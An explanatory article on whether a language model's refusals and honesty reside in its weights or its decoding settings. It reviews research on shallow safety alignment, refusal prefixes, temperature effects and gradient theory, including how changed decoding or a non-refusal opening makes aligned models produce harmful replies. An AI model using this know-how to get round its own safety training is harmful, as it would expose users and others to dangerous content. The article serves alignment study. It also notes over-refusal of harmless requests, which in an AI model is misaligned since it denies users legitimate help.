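# How much of a language model's aligned behaviour is in its weights and how much in the decoding procedure

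## What do the weights decide, and what does the decoding procedure decide?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a question, it computes how probable each possible next word is. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine these probabilities. Separate software then picks a word according to a rule, called the decoding procedure, and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

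Companies align their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and signal when they are unsure. A model's replies depend on both its weights and the decoding procedure, and changing the decoding procedure alone can turn a refusal into an answer. People still talk about refusal and honesty as properties of the model. How much of the good behaviour belongs to the weights and how much to the decoding procedure depends partly on measurement and partly on what it means for behaviour to belong to either.

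### From a prompt to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, go through a single step. The network turns the text so far into a list of internal numbers, the vector h. It compares h with a learned vector w_i for every token i in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score, or logit: z_i = w_i·h + b_i, where b_i is a learned constant. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

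p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose someone asks an aligned model for something dangerous, and the model can begin its reply only with "I cannot", "Sure" or "Well". (A real tokenizer would split "I cannot" in two, but we treat it as one token here.) If the logits are 3.81, 1.39 and 0, their exponentials are about 45, 4 and 1, which add up to 50, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

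P(reply | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × P(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

If "I cannot" has probability 0.90, "help" follows it with probability 0.70, and "with" follows that with probability 0.50, then the probability of "I cannot help with" is their product, 0.315. Any particular long reply is very improbable because there are so many possible replies. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The probability that the model refuses is therefore the sum of the probabilities of every reply that would count as a refusal. Nobody can add these up directly, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling many replies and calculating the fraction that are refusals.

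The weights determine the logits for a given text, and under controlled conditions the same text produces the same logits every time. Randomness enters only when the decoder samples a token.

### From probabilities to a reply

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example it produces a refusal every time, and would still do so if the probabilities were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "I cannot" comes up nine times in ten.

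Temperature (T) reshapes the probabilities before the draw, by dividing every logit by T. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that one gets the same result from the probabilities alone:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the weights of 45, 4 and 1 become 2025, 16 and 1, and the probability of refusal rises to 0.992. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, so the weights become about 6.7, 2 and 1, and the probability of refusal falls to 0.69. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that offers "temperature 0" usually switches to greedy decoding.

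Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's, so the cutoff is stricter when the top token is more probable.

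| Decoding procedure | "I cannot" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95, T = 1 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Min-p 0.1, T = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same weights. Even the order of the decoding steps affects which openings can be sampled. Applying top-p at 0.9 before the temperature leaves only the refusal. If T = 2 is applied first, the top two openings have a combined probability of just under 0.90, so top-p keeps all three.

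Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that always aiming for the most probable text gives writing that is too predictable, while sampling from the full vocabulary gives writing that is much less probable than what humans write. Truncation is meant to avoid both problems by sampling only from the more probable tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that sampling from the full vocabulary fails partly because the softmax has to give every token some probability, including absurd ones. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) supports truncation with a theorem. If the model's log-probabilities fall short of the true ones by at most δ, then a probability cut-off of 1 − exp(−δ) or higher discards every token whose true probability is zero, though it may discard good tokens as well.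 With δ = 0.05, the cut-off is about 0.049.

Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always preserves the top choice. If the model ranks "I cannot" above "Sure", raising the temperature shrinks the lead of "I cannot" but never reverses the order.

That guarantee covers a single token, not a whole reply. Tempering whole replies would mean normalising over every possible sequence, so in practice decoders temper each token separately, which can give different results. Mattei and Loureiro give an example of a model that writes only two tokens. The first choice is nearly even, 0.51 to 0.49. The second choice is also nearly even after the likelier first token, but 99% certain after the other. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the less likely first token more common, so more replies have a predictable second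 token. The entropy of the whole reply (a measure of how spread out the possibilities are) therefore falls, from about 1.077 to 1.053. The effect is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real models, but it is a reason to measure how a refusal rate responds to temperature instead of assuming that it changes smoothly.

Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explain that a server often processes one user's prompt in a batch with other people's. The size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, which can change the rounding. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it can then differ. The same prompt can therefore get different replies at temperature 0 even without sampling.

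### What alignment training does to the probabilities

A base model has had only the first and longest stage of training, predicting the next token in a huge body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Models with further training to be helpful, honest and harmless are called aligned models.

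The further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good example replies token by token. Next is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning adjusts one token at a time, while RLHF uses a score for the complete reply and can also teach the model what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting point. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

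To say how far training has moved a model, researchers use the KL divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P gives more probability to outcomes to which Q gives little. If the base model in the example gave the three openings probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model, using natural logarithms, would be 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.60) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.30), or about 1.76. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q gives 1.80. Further into the reply, the aligned model might give three candidates probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while the base model gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The divergence there is only 0.006. Measuring the KL divergence at each position shows where in a reply training changed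 the probabilities most.

It also puts the effects of training and temperature on one scale. In this invented case, raising the aligned model's sampling temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 moves its opening probabilities by about 0.18, a tenth of the distance that training moved them. Mattei and Loureiro show that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

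### Decoding rules that know nothing about harm

Temperature and truncation use only the size of each probability, so neither distinguishes a refusal from a recipe for poison, or a true statement from a false one. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely opening even more likely. At T = 0.5, the aligned model's refusals rise from 0.90 to 0.992, but the base model's fall from 0.10 to about 0.02 because its most likely opening is "Sure". Raising the temperature doesn't make the base model refuse reliably either, because "I cannot" is the least likely of its three openings and no temperature can lift it above one third.

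A reward model is a different sort of input. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, set out the goal that RLHF usually pursues: maximise the expected reward, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

Here π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability for reply y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the reply's content, whereas temperature raises each probability to a power. If the base model gives the refusal a probability of 0.10 and the other two replies 0.60 and 0.30, then with a reward of 2 for the refusal, 0 for the others and β set to 0.5, the refusal's probability rises to about 0.86.

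RLHF tries to build this reweighting into the weights, but the formula also allows it to happen during decoding. The simplest way to do this with a reward model is to sample several replies and return the one with the highest score (best-of-n). The decoder can also use a second language model with different training. Both methods add information about what is harmful or preferred, which another set of weights had to learn first. Using the word "decoding" for both these methods and temperature invites confusion, because a low temperature can make a model more truthful only if its own weights already favoured the truth, while a reward model may supply something they lacked.

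### Three tests for "in the weights"

Every probability the model assigns comes from its weights, including the 0.08 on "Sure". So anyone who says that a model's refusals are "in the weights" presumably means something stronger. There are at least three things they could mean, and the claim can be true of a model in one sense but false in another.

The **decoder test** checks whether a behaviour persists when the decoder changes. The example model passes when the change is from greedy decoding to T = 0.5, but does badly at T = 2, where almost a third of its replies open differently. A pass means little without a list of the settings tried, and it is easy to pass at settings that cut off the tail of the distribution.

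The **probability test** checks whether nearly all the probability lies on the behaviour, not just whether the behaviour is the top choice. Greedy decoding gives the same output whether the behaviour's probability is 0.90 or 0.9999, but at T = 1 the reply opens differently one time in ten in the first case and one time in ten thousand in the second. The softmax never gives an alternative a probability of exactly zero, so the behaviour's probability can't reach 1. How close it needs to be depends on how many replies the model will write and how bad the exceptions are. A high probability at T = 1 does not guarantee a pass on the decoder test. For example, a refusal with probability 0.999, against 0.0008 and 0.0002 for the alternatives, drops to about 0.96 at T = 2.

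In the **representation test**, researchers check whether the vector h, which is computed before the first token is chosen, already separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. If it does, the decision doesn't depend only on which opening happens to be sampled. But a model could represent a request as harmful and still give "Sure" a probability of 0.08, so the test provides evidence about where a behaviour comes from and is a poor guide to how often it will fail.

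Outsiders can hardly run the decoder test on the strongest commercial models any more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be switched off. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 5 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave all three out. Outsiders can still send the same prompt many times and count the refusals, which gives a rough version of the probability test at whatever setting the company chose. To read h or try their own decoder, they need a model whose weights anyone can download.

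## Which tokens does alignment training change?

To see where alignment training has changed a model, researchers give the base model and its aligned version the same prompt and partial reply, then compare their probabilities for the next token. They repeat this for every token in the reply. Both models get the same text at each step, so any difference in their probabilities comes from their weights. However, the result depends heavily on whose reply the researchers use.

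### Mostly the same top choice

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding, so every token was the one the chat model ranked first. They then checked how the untuned Llama-2-7B ranked each of those tokens. They call a position *unshifted* if the base model also ranked the token first, *marginal* if it ranked the token second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked the token lower. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. The paper reports a slightly lower shifted share, 5% to 7%, across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama-2 and Mistral.

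Alignment training mostly changes tokens that set the tone or organise the reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", and words of refusal and caution, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carry facts mostly stay the same. In one reply whose answer was "Chihuahua", most of the informative words, including the breed's name, weight and length, were the base model's first choice given the preceding words. The differences also shrink as a reply goes on. From about the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranks, on average, within the base model's top five.

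Classifying tokens by rank can miss large changes in probability. In the earlier example with three openings, training raised the probability of "I cannot" from 0.10 to 0.90, but this scheme would classify the change as "marginal" because the base model ranks that opening third. A token that rose from 0.40 to 0.99 while staying in first place would count as unshifted, although the base model would choose a different token 60% of the time at T = 1.

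The base model also continues the aligned model's text at every position, rather than its own. If it wrote the reply alone and the mismatches were evenly spaced, it would pick a different token within about four or five positions, and from then on it would be writing a different reply. So two models can have an agreement rate of 78% and still answer the same question in completely different ways.

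### Getting the style from a prompt

If base models mainly lack an assistant's style, a few examples in the prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which puts general instructions and three sample exchanges before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. In one sample, the user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the reply comforts the user, objects on ethical grounds and suggests something better. URIAL changes neither the weights nor the decoding procedure, which was greedy throughout.

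OpenAI's models scored the replies from 1 to 5. On 200 harmful prompts, Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 for safety with a bare question-and-answer template, 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with eight examples in the prompt. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 5.00. Averaged over safety and five other qualities, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, the prompted Mistral-7B (4.63) beat Mistral's own fine-tuned version (4.44), and the prompted Llama-2-70B narrowly beat its chat version. The prompted Llama-2-7B scored below its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47.

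These base models could evidently write safe replies, but didn't by default. A prompt changes the text the probabilities depend on, not the weights or the decoding procedure, and its effect lasts only as long as someone keeps it there. Lin and colleagues don't recommend dropping training everywhere, and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need it.

They took their findings as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) complain in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that nobody had defined "knowledge",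 "capabilities" or "format". Supporters variously cited how few examples a model needs, how few weights have to change, or how well prompts work. Critics, including Lambert, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training.

Their alternative is to ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task, if the program can use the model's weights for free:

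C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the weights and P a program. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without θ but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that worked. Some programs of 151 kilobytes achieved strong results. By comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 14 gigabytes, roughly 90,000 times as much. With only pre-trained weights, though, the best scores usually required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude.

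The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so refusals are untested. One of the three kinds of program is a compactly stored set of changes to the weights. "Superficial" here means that an adaptation adds little information, so a behaviour can be superficial and still be entirely in the weights.

### How refusals begin

Refusals seem to fit the hypothesis best because they are so uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two aligned models. Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

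When replies from the base models were started with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Base models are trained on a great deal of ordinary text, in which people who say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it. Shorter prefixes were less effective. "I am unable" left 8.1% of replies harmful for Llama and 3.9% for Gemma, while "I apologize" left about 14% harmful for both, presumably because an apology can be followed by almost anything.

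Qi and colleagues therefore suspected that alignment training had mostly taught the models how to begin a reply. To check, they took harmful answers to the same 330 instructions, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked, and measured the KL divergence of each aligned model from its base at every token position. In both families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They call this *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that training changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, enough to produce a basic refusal. They also found that alignment protects much less against harmful content when a reply does not open with a refusal.

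*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) turns the definition of shallow alignment into two conditions. The model must be well aligned over the first few tokens of its reply, and its KL divergence from the base model must stay small at later positions. A model that met the first condition but not the second would be deeply aligned.

Lin and colleagues also saw the divergence fall as replies went on, but they measured it on text the aligned model had written. When such a reply is a refusal, agreement at later positions is harmless, because both models are finishing a sentence that began with "I cannot". When the reply is a harmful answer, agreement means the aligned model continues much as its base model would, and the base model tends to comply.

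### Retraining only the last step

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to put a number on the superficial part. They froze everything in the base model that produces the vector h and added a trainable correction, ΔW, to W, the matrix of token vectors that turns h into logits:

logits = (W + ΔW) h

They trained ΔW to minimise the KL divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and the aligned model's. They call whatever ΔW can learn *superficial knowledge*. ΔW can make some tokens more likely than others, but it cannot change how the model processes the text it has read.

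Each cell in the table gives the figures for the base model, the base model with the correction, and the aligned model, in that order. "Harmful" is the share of replies to 100 harmful requests that a GPT judge gave the worst possible score.

| Model | Maths answers correct | Harmful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 14% → 23% | 66% → 0% → 0% | 34% → 66% → 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 7% → 23% → 32% | 80% → 0% → 0% | 23% → 55% → 71% |
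| Mistral-7B | 22% → 28% → 44% | 92% → 12% → 6% | 33% → 64% → 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 64% → 67% → 72% | 29% → 0% → 0% | 40% → 65% → 74% |

For the two Llama models, the correction recovered all of the gain in safety, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. For Mistral, it recovered only a quarter of the gain in mathematics.

A worked problem shows most clearly what the correction fails to reproduce. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the plain Llama base model adds three unit prices and gets $203. With the correction, it works step by step and gets the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The aligned model gets the correct total, $694. Correcting the last matrix was enough to produce the step-by-step layout, but apparently not the right addition. The position-by-position comparison fits this. The correction brings the divergence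 close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, where the base and aligned models differ most, but a gap remains further into the reply.

Chen and colleagues' own comparisons give some reason to doubt that this makes safety a matter of style. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples, the original evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, harmful replies rose from 66% to 84%. The model learned to sound like an assistant but did not learn to refuse. With URIAL, the same model's rate was only 7%, but the method failed on Qwen, which mostly ended its reply at once.

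The perfect safety scores are also limited evidence. All 100 requests in that test were harmful, so a correction that made the model refuse too readily would have scored just as well. The model didn't refuse everything, since its maths and truthfulness scores went up, but the test included no harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Chen and colleagues also used greedy decoding and a single run, so a score of 0% doesn't show whether less probable replies would be safe.

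ΔW is a change to the weights. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers in h, so ΔW has about 131 million entries, 2% of the size of the model. It is applied at the end of the network, just before decoding, but it was learned from an aligned model's probabilities, and no setting of temperature or top-p could reproduce it.

### How much can a few tokens carry?

It is tempting to go from "training changes few positions" to "training changes little". The chain rule gives one reason to resist. For whole replies, the KL divergence of an aligned model P from its base Q is a sum over positions t:

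KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[ KL( P(· | y_<t) ‖ Q(· | y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the reply before position t, and E is an average over replies sampled from P. In the earlier example, the opening contributed 1.76 and a later position about 0.006, but 300 such positions would together contribute about as much as the opening.

In the formula, the divergence along the harmful answers adds almost nothing to the total, however large it is, because those answers came from another model and the aligned model would hardly ever write them. Measuring this divergence is still useful for showing how the aligned model would behave if a reply went that way, but it doesn't give the distance between the two models.

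The same two models can look far apart or close together, depending on which replies a researcher uses to compare them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained models to reason about safety policies before answering, then compared each trained model with its starting model on safe and unsafe replies. Divergence was lower on average for unsafe replies, although the two groups overlapped a good deal. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe replies come from behaviour the starting model already had.

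*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens that are more probable under a Llama base model than under an aligned one. Harmful contexts had more of these tokens than ordinary contexts at every position, and the most common were punctuation and formatting. This suggests that training's effects extend well past the opening tokens. However, the comparison is imperfect because the base model was Llama 3.1 and the aligned one Llama 3, and because a probability shift of a millionth counts equally with a shift of a half.

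The best evidence that a few positions can matter a lot comes from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses a symmetric relative of KL divergence to compare Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More than 98% of positions showed almost no divergence with one training recipe, SimpleRL, and over 83% with a less constrained recipe, DAPO. On average, the differences were largest at the start of a reply and rose a little again near the end.

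The researchers then mixed the two models. The base model wrote the reply, but wherever the two models' token probabilities differed by more than a threshold, the trained model supplied the token. On its own, the base model solved 8% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. With about 38 tokens per reply from the SimpleRL model, under 4% of the text, it solved over 25%, as many as the SimpleRL model did. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's replies brought accuracy back down to 8%. The DAPO model solved 45%, and the base model needed about 280 of its tokens per reply, or 8% of the text, to match it.

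At the positions where the models differed, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues' scheme would classify most of these positions as unshifted or marginal, yet swapping tokens there restored or erased the entire gain. The base model could have generated all of these tokens, but it had no way to identify which positions mattered or which candidate to choose. The experimenters identified both by comparing the base model with the trained one, a comparison that temperature and truncation can't make.

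The refusal-prefix experiment has a similar gap. Qi and colleagues added "I apologize, but I cannot" only to replies to harmful requests, so they had already decided which requests to refuse. If they had added it to every reply, the base model would have refused harmless requests too. An aligned model has to produce the prefix for some prompts and not for others. Whether it produces the prefix depends on the whole prompt, even though the difference may appear in the probabilities of only five or six tokens.

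Divergence can also peak at the start of a reply without any training, when the weights are identical. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with and without safety instructions in its prompt. On 500 harmful examples, the divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th, with large contributions from "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". The start of a reply usually shows whether the model will help, so anything that changes that choice will probably have its largest effect there.

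### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives training more tokens to change. The share that changes also depends on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' classes to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, very close to the 2023 figures. Reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same question, left 95.1% unshifted and shifted 0.2%.

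Differences over a reply fade less consistently when one of the models is trained to reason. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, took replies from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on a stronger model's output). They measured how often much smaller Qwen models without reasoning training would have chosen a different token. The mismatch rate fell steeply at first, to about 0.2, but then rose to around 0.3 and stayed there. Most mismatches came at the start of a sentence, with words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Model size can't explain much of this, since a small reasoning model from the same family matched the large one closely throughout.

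At least some of these models also no longer begin their refusals with a stock first token. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled replies to harmful requests from two distilled DeepSeek models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The great majority opened with something like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar pattern in four other reasoning models. In three of them, the first word of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse no better than chance, and in GPT-OSS-20B it did only slightly better.

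The opening still has a strong effect on what follows. When Yang and colleagues made the 8-billion-parameter model begin its reasoning with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", harmful replies on one benchmark fell from 37% to 4%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they fell from 49% to 20%. Longer openings were not reliably better. With the eight-token opening "Let's think about safety first.", the rates were 11% and 25%, and the larger model's errors on a test of needless refusals rose from 5% to 22%. A fixed opening makes a model more cautious in general, rather than better at recognising dangerous requests.

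Safety training aimed at the reasoning itself can spread the change over more of the reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that on safety prompts, divergence from the base model stays high through both the reasoning and the answer, which is the opposite of the shallow pattern; on general prompts, it is very low. But a large divergence from the base model is not in itself a sign of safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that, among 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, reasoning models are at least 14 times as far from the ordinary instruction-tuned model as that model is from its base. For one of these reasoning models, the divergence was 345.7 on benign prompts and 345.1 on adversarial ones, so the change had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

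A fairer comparison is between two models with the same reply format, one with safety alignment and one without. *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes this comparison for a system that assesses a conversation before deciding whether to answer. Both versions differed sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, simply because the base model starts answering at once. The divergence between the two versions was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that states the decision, and then faded.

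## Why does training concentrate on the first tokens, and can it reach further?

Safety training often changes the opening of a reply far more than the rest. Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the quantity being minimised. If later tokens contribute little to the gradient, training tends to change their probabilities little. Two papers from 2026 give different explanations for why the contribution might be small. One is that later tokens no longer affect how harmful the reply is, and the other is that the base model already predicts them well.

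### Harm that the first tokens settle

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses the usual objective of RLHF, written in terms of harm instead of reward:

minimise λ · E[Harm(y)] + KL(P_θ‖P_base)

Here y is a complete reply, Harm(y) is a score from 0 to 1, and λ sets how heavily harm counts. E is an average over replies the model itself generates.

Let h_t be the expected harm after t tokens, meaning the average harm if the model finishes the reply from there. The change that token t brings is Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1}. The harm of any reply is then its expected harm before the first token plus all the later changes:

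Harm(y) = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T

At each step the possible changes average to zero, because h_{t−1} is the average over every possible next token. Changes at different positions are also uncorrelated, so the variance of harm is the sum of one term per position, I_t = E[Δ_t²]. Young calls I_t the *harm information* at position t.

Suppose every reply has three tokens and the base model chooses the first with the same probabilities as before. A reply that starts with "I cannot" always has harm 0, and one that starts with "Sure" always has harm 1. After "Well", the model writes "no" (harm 0) or "first" (harm 1) with equal probability. The third token is a full stop or an exclamation mark and doesn't affect the harm. The expected harm before the first token is chosen is 0.10 × 0 + 0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.75.

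| First token | Probability | h_1 | Δ_1 | Gradient for its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 0.10 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.075 |
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.150 |
| "Well" | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.075 |

The harm information is 0.1125 at the first position, 0.30 × 0.5² = 0.075 at the second, and zero at the third. All of the information at the second position comes from replies that began with "Well". The total, 0.1875, is the variance of harm.

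The last column comes from Young's main theorem:

∇_θ E[Harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t , ∇_θ log P_θ(y_t | y_<t) ) ]

The term ∇_θ log P_θ is the *score function*, the direction in which to move the weights to make a token more probable. The covariance measures whether making some tokens more probable also increases expected harm. If every next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. For a single logit, the covariance is the token's probability times its Δ. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logits of "I cannot" and "Well" and lowers the logit of "Sure". At the second position, it raises the logit of "no" and lowers the logit of "first" if the first token was "Well", but the gradient is zero if the first token was "Sure".

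Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero beyond the *harm horizon*, the point after which nothing affects harm. If harm is mostly but not entirely settled, the gradient is at most proportional to √I_t, where I_t is the harm information at position t, so a position with a hundredth of the harm information can have up to a tenth of the gradient. For small λ, the KL divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to λ²I_t.

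Real models use the same weights at every position, so training that changes the opening also affects later tokens. Young proves that beyond the horizon these side effects are uncorrelated with expected harm. A difference between the aligned and base models late in a reply therefore doesn't prove deep alignment. A better test is whether the aligned model is more likely than its base to return to a safe reply after a harmful start. Young proposes this test but reports no experiments.

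The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the early tokens determine the harm. A model that wrote "Sure" and then refused would have done no harm. Suppose the base model refuses 1% of the time after writing "Sure". The gradient for the token that starts the refusal is then 0.60 × 0.01 × (−0.99), or about −0.006, which is small but not zero. As training lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.001, this gradient shrinks to about −0.00001.

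Qi and colleagues had already given this explanation informally. RLHF scores a model's own replies, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never has the chance to be rewarded for breaking off a harmful reply. Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap because people who write example replies don't naturally start following a harmful instruction and then refuse.

Young's description of shallow alignment as the optimal solution to the standard objective holds only if turning back partway through a reply cannot reduce harm. The exact optimum multiplies the base probability of each reply by exp(−λ · Harm) and normalises the results, the same reweighting as in RLHF with a reward model. If the base model turns back after "Sure" 1% of the time, and harm is 0 for turning back and 1 for carrying on, then with λ = 5 the weights are 0.01 and 0.99 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The optimal model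 would therefore turn back about 60% of the time. In this case the objective favours deep alignment, but training rarely reaches the states where the model could learn it.

### Refusals that the base model can already finish

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers an explanation without a harm score, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It builds on the base model's tendency to keep refusing once a refusal has begun. The paper defines *autoregressive consistency* to mean that, for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each next token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε.

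If p is the list of next-token probabilities and z the list of logits, the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ shows how each probability responds to each logit. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is no more than their sum:

‖A‖² = tr(A²) ≤ tr(A) = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

One token has a probability above 1 − ε, so the right-hand side is less than 1 − (1 − ε)², which is less than 2ε. The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits. If the gradient of the logits with respect to the weights has size at most C, then:

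‖∇_θ p‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖∇_θ z‖ < C√(2ε)

At ε = 0.01 the bound is about 0.14C, so late probabilities would respond only weakly to any change in the weights. The paper extends the argument to many training steps, but the proof requires a learning rate that falls as the number of steps grows. This limits how far the weights can move in total, which by itself helps keep late probabilities near their starting values.

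The measured probabilities are much lower than the argument requires. The researchers took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. It rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. They note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings can carry the same meaning, and they treat the result as a soft version of their assumption. But at ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules nothing out for these models, because the eigenvalues of A are never above 1 and so no softmax can exceed C.

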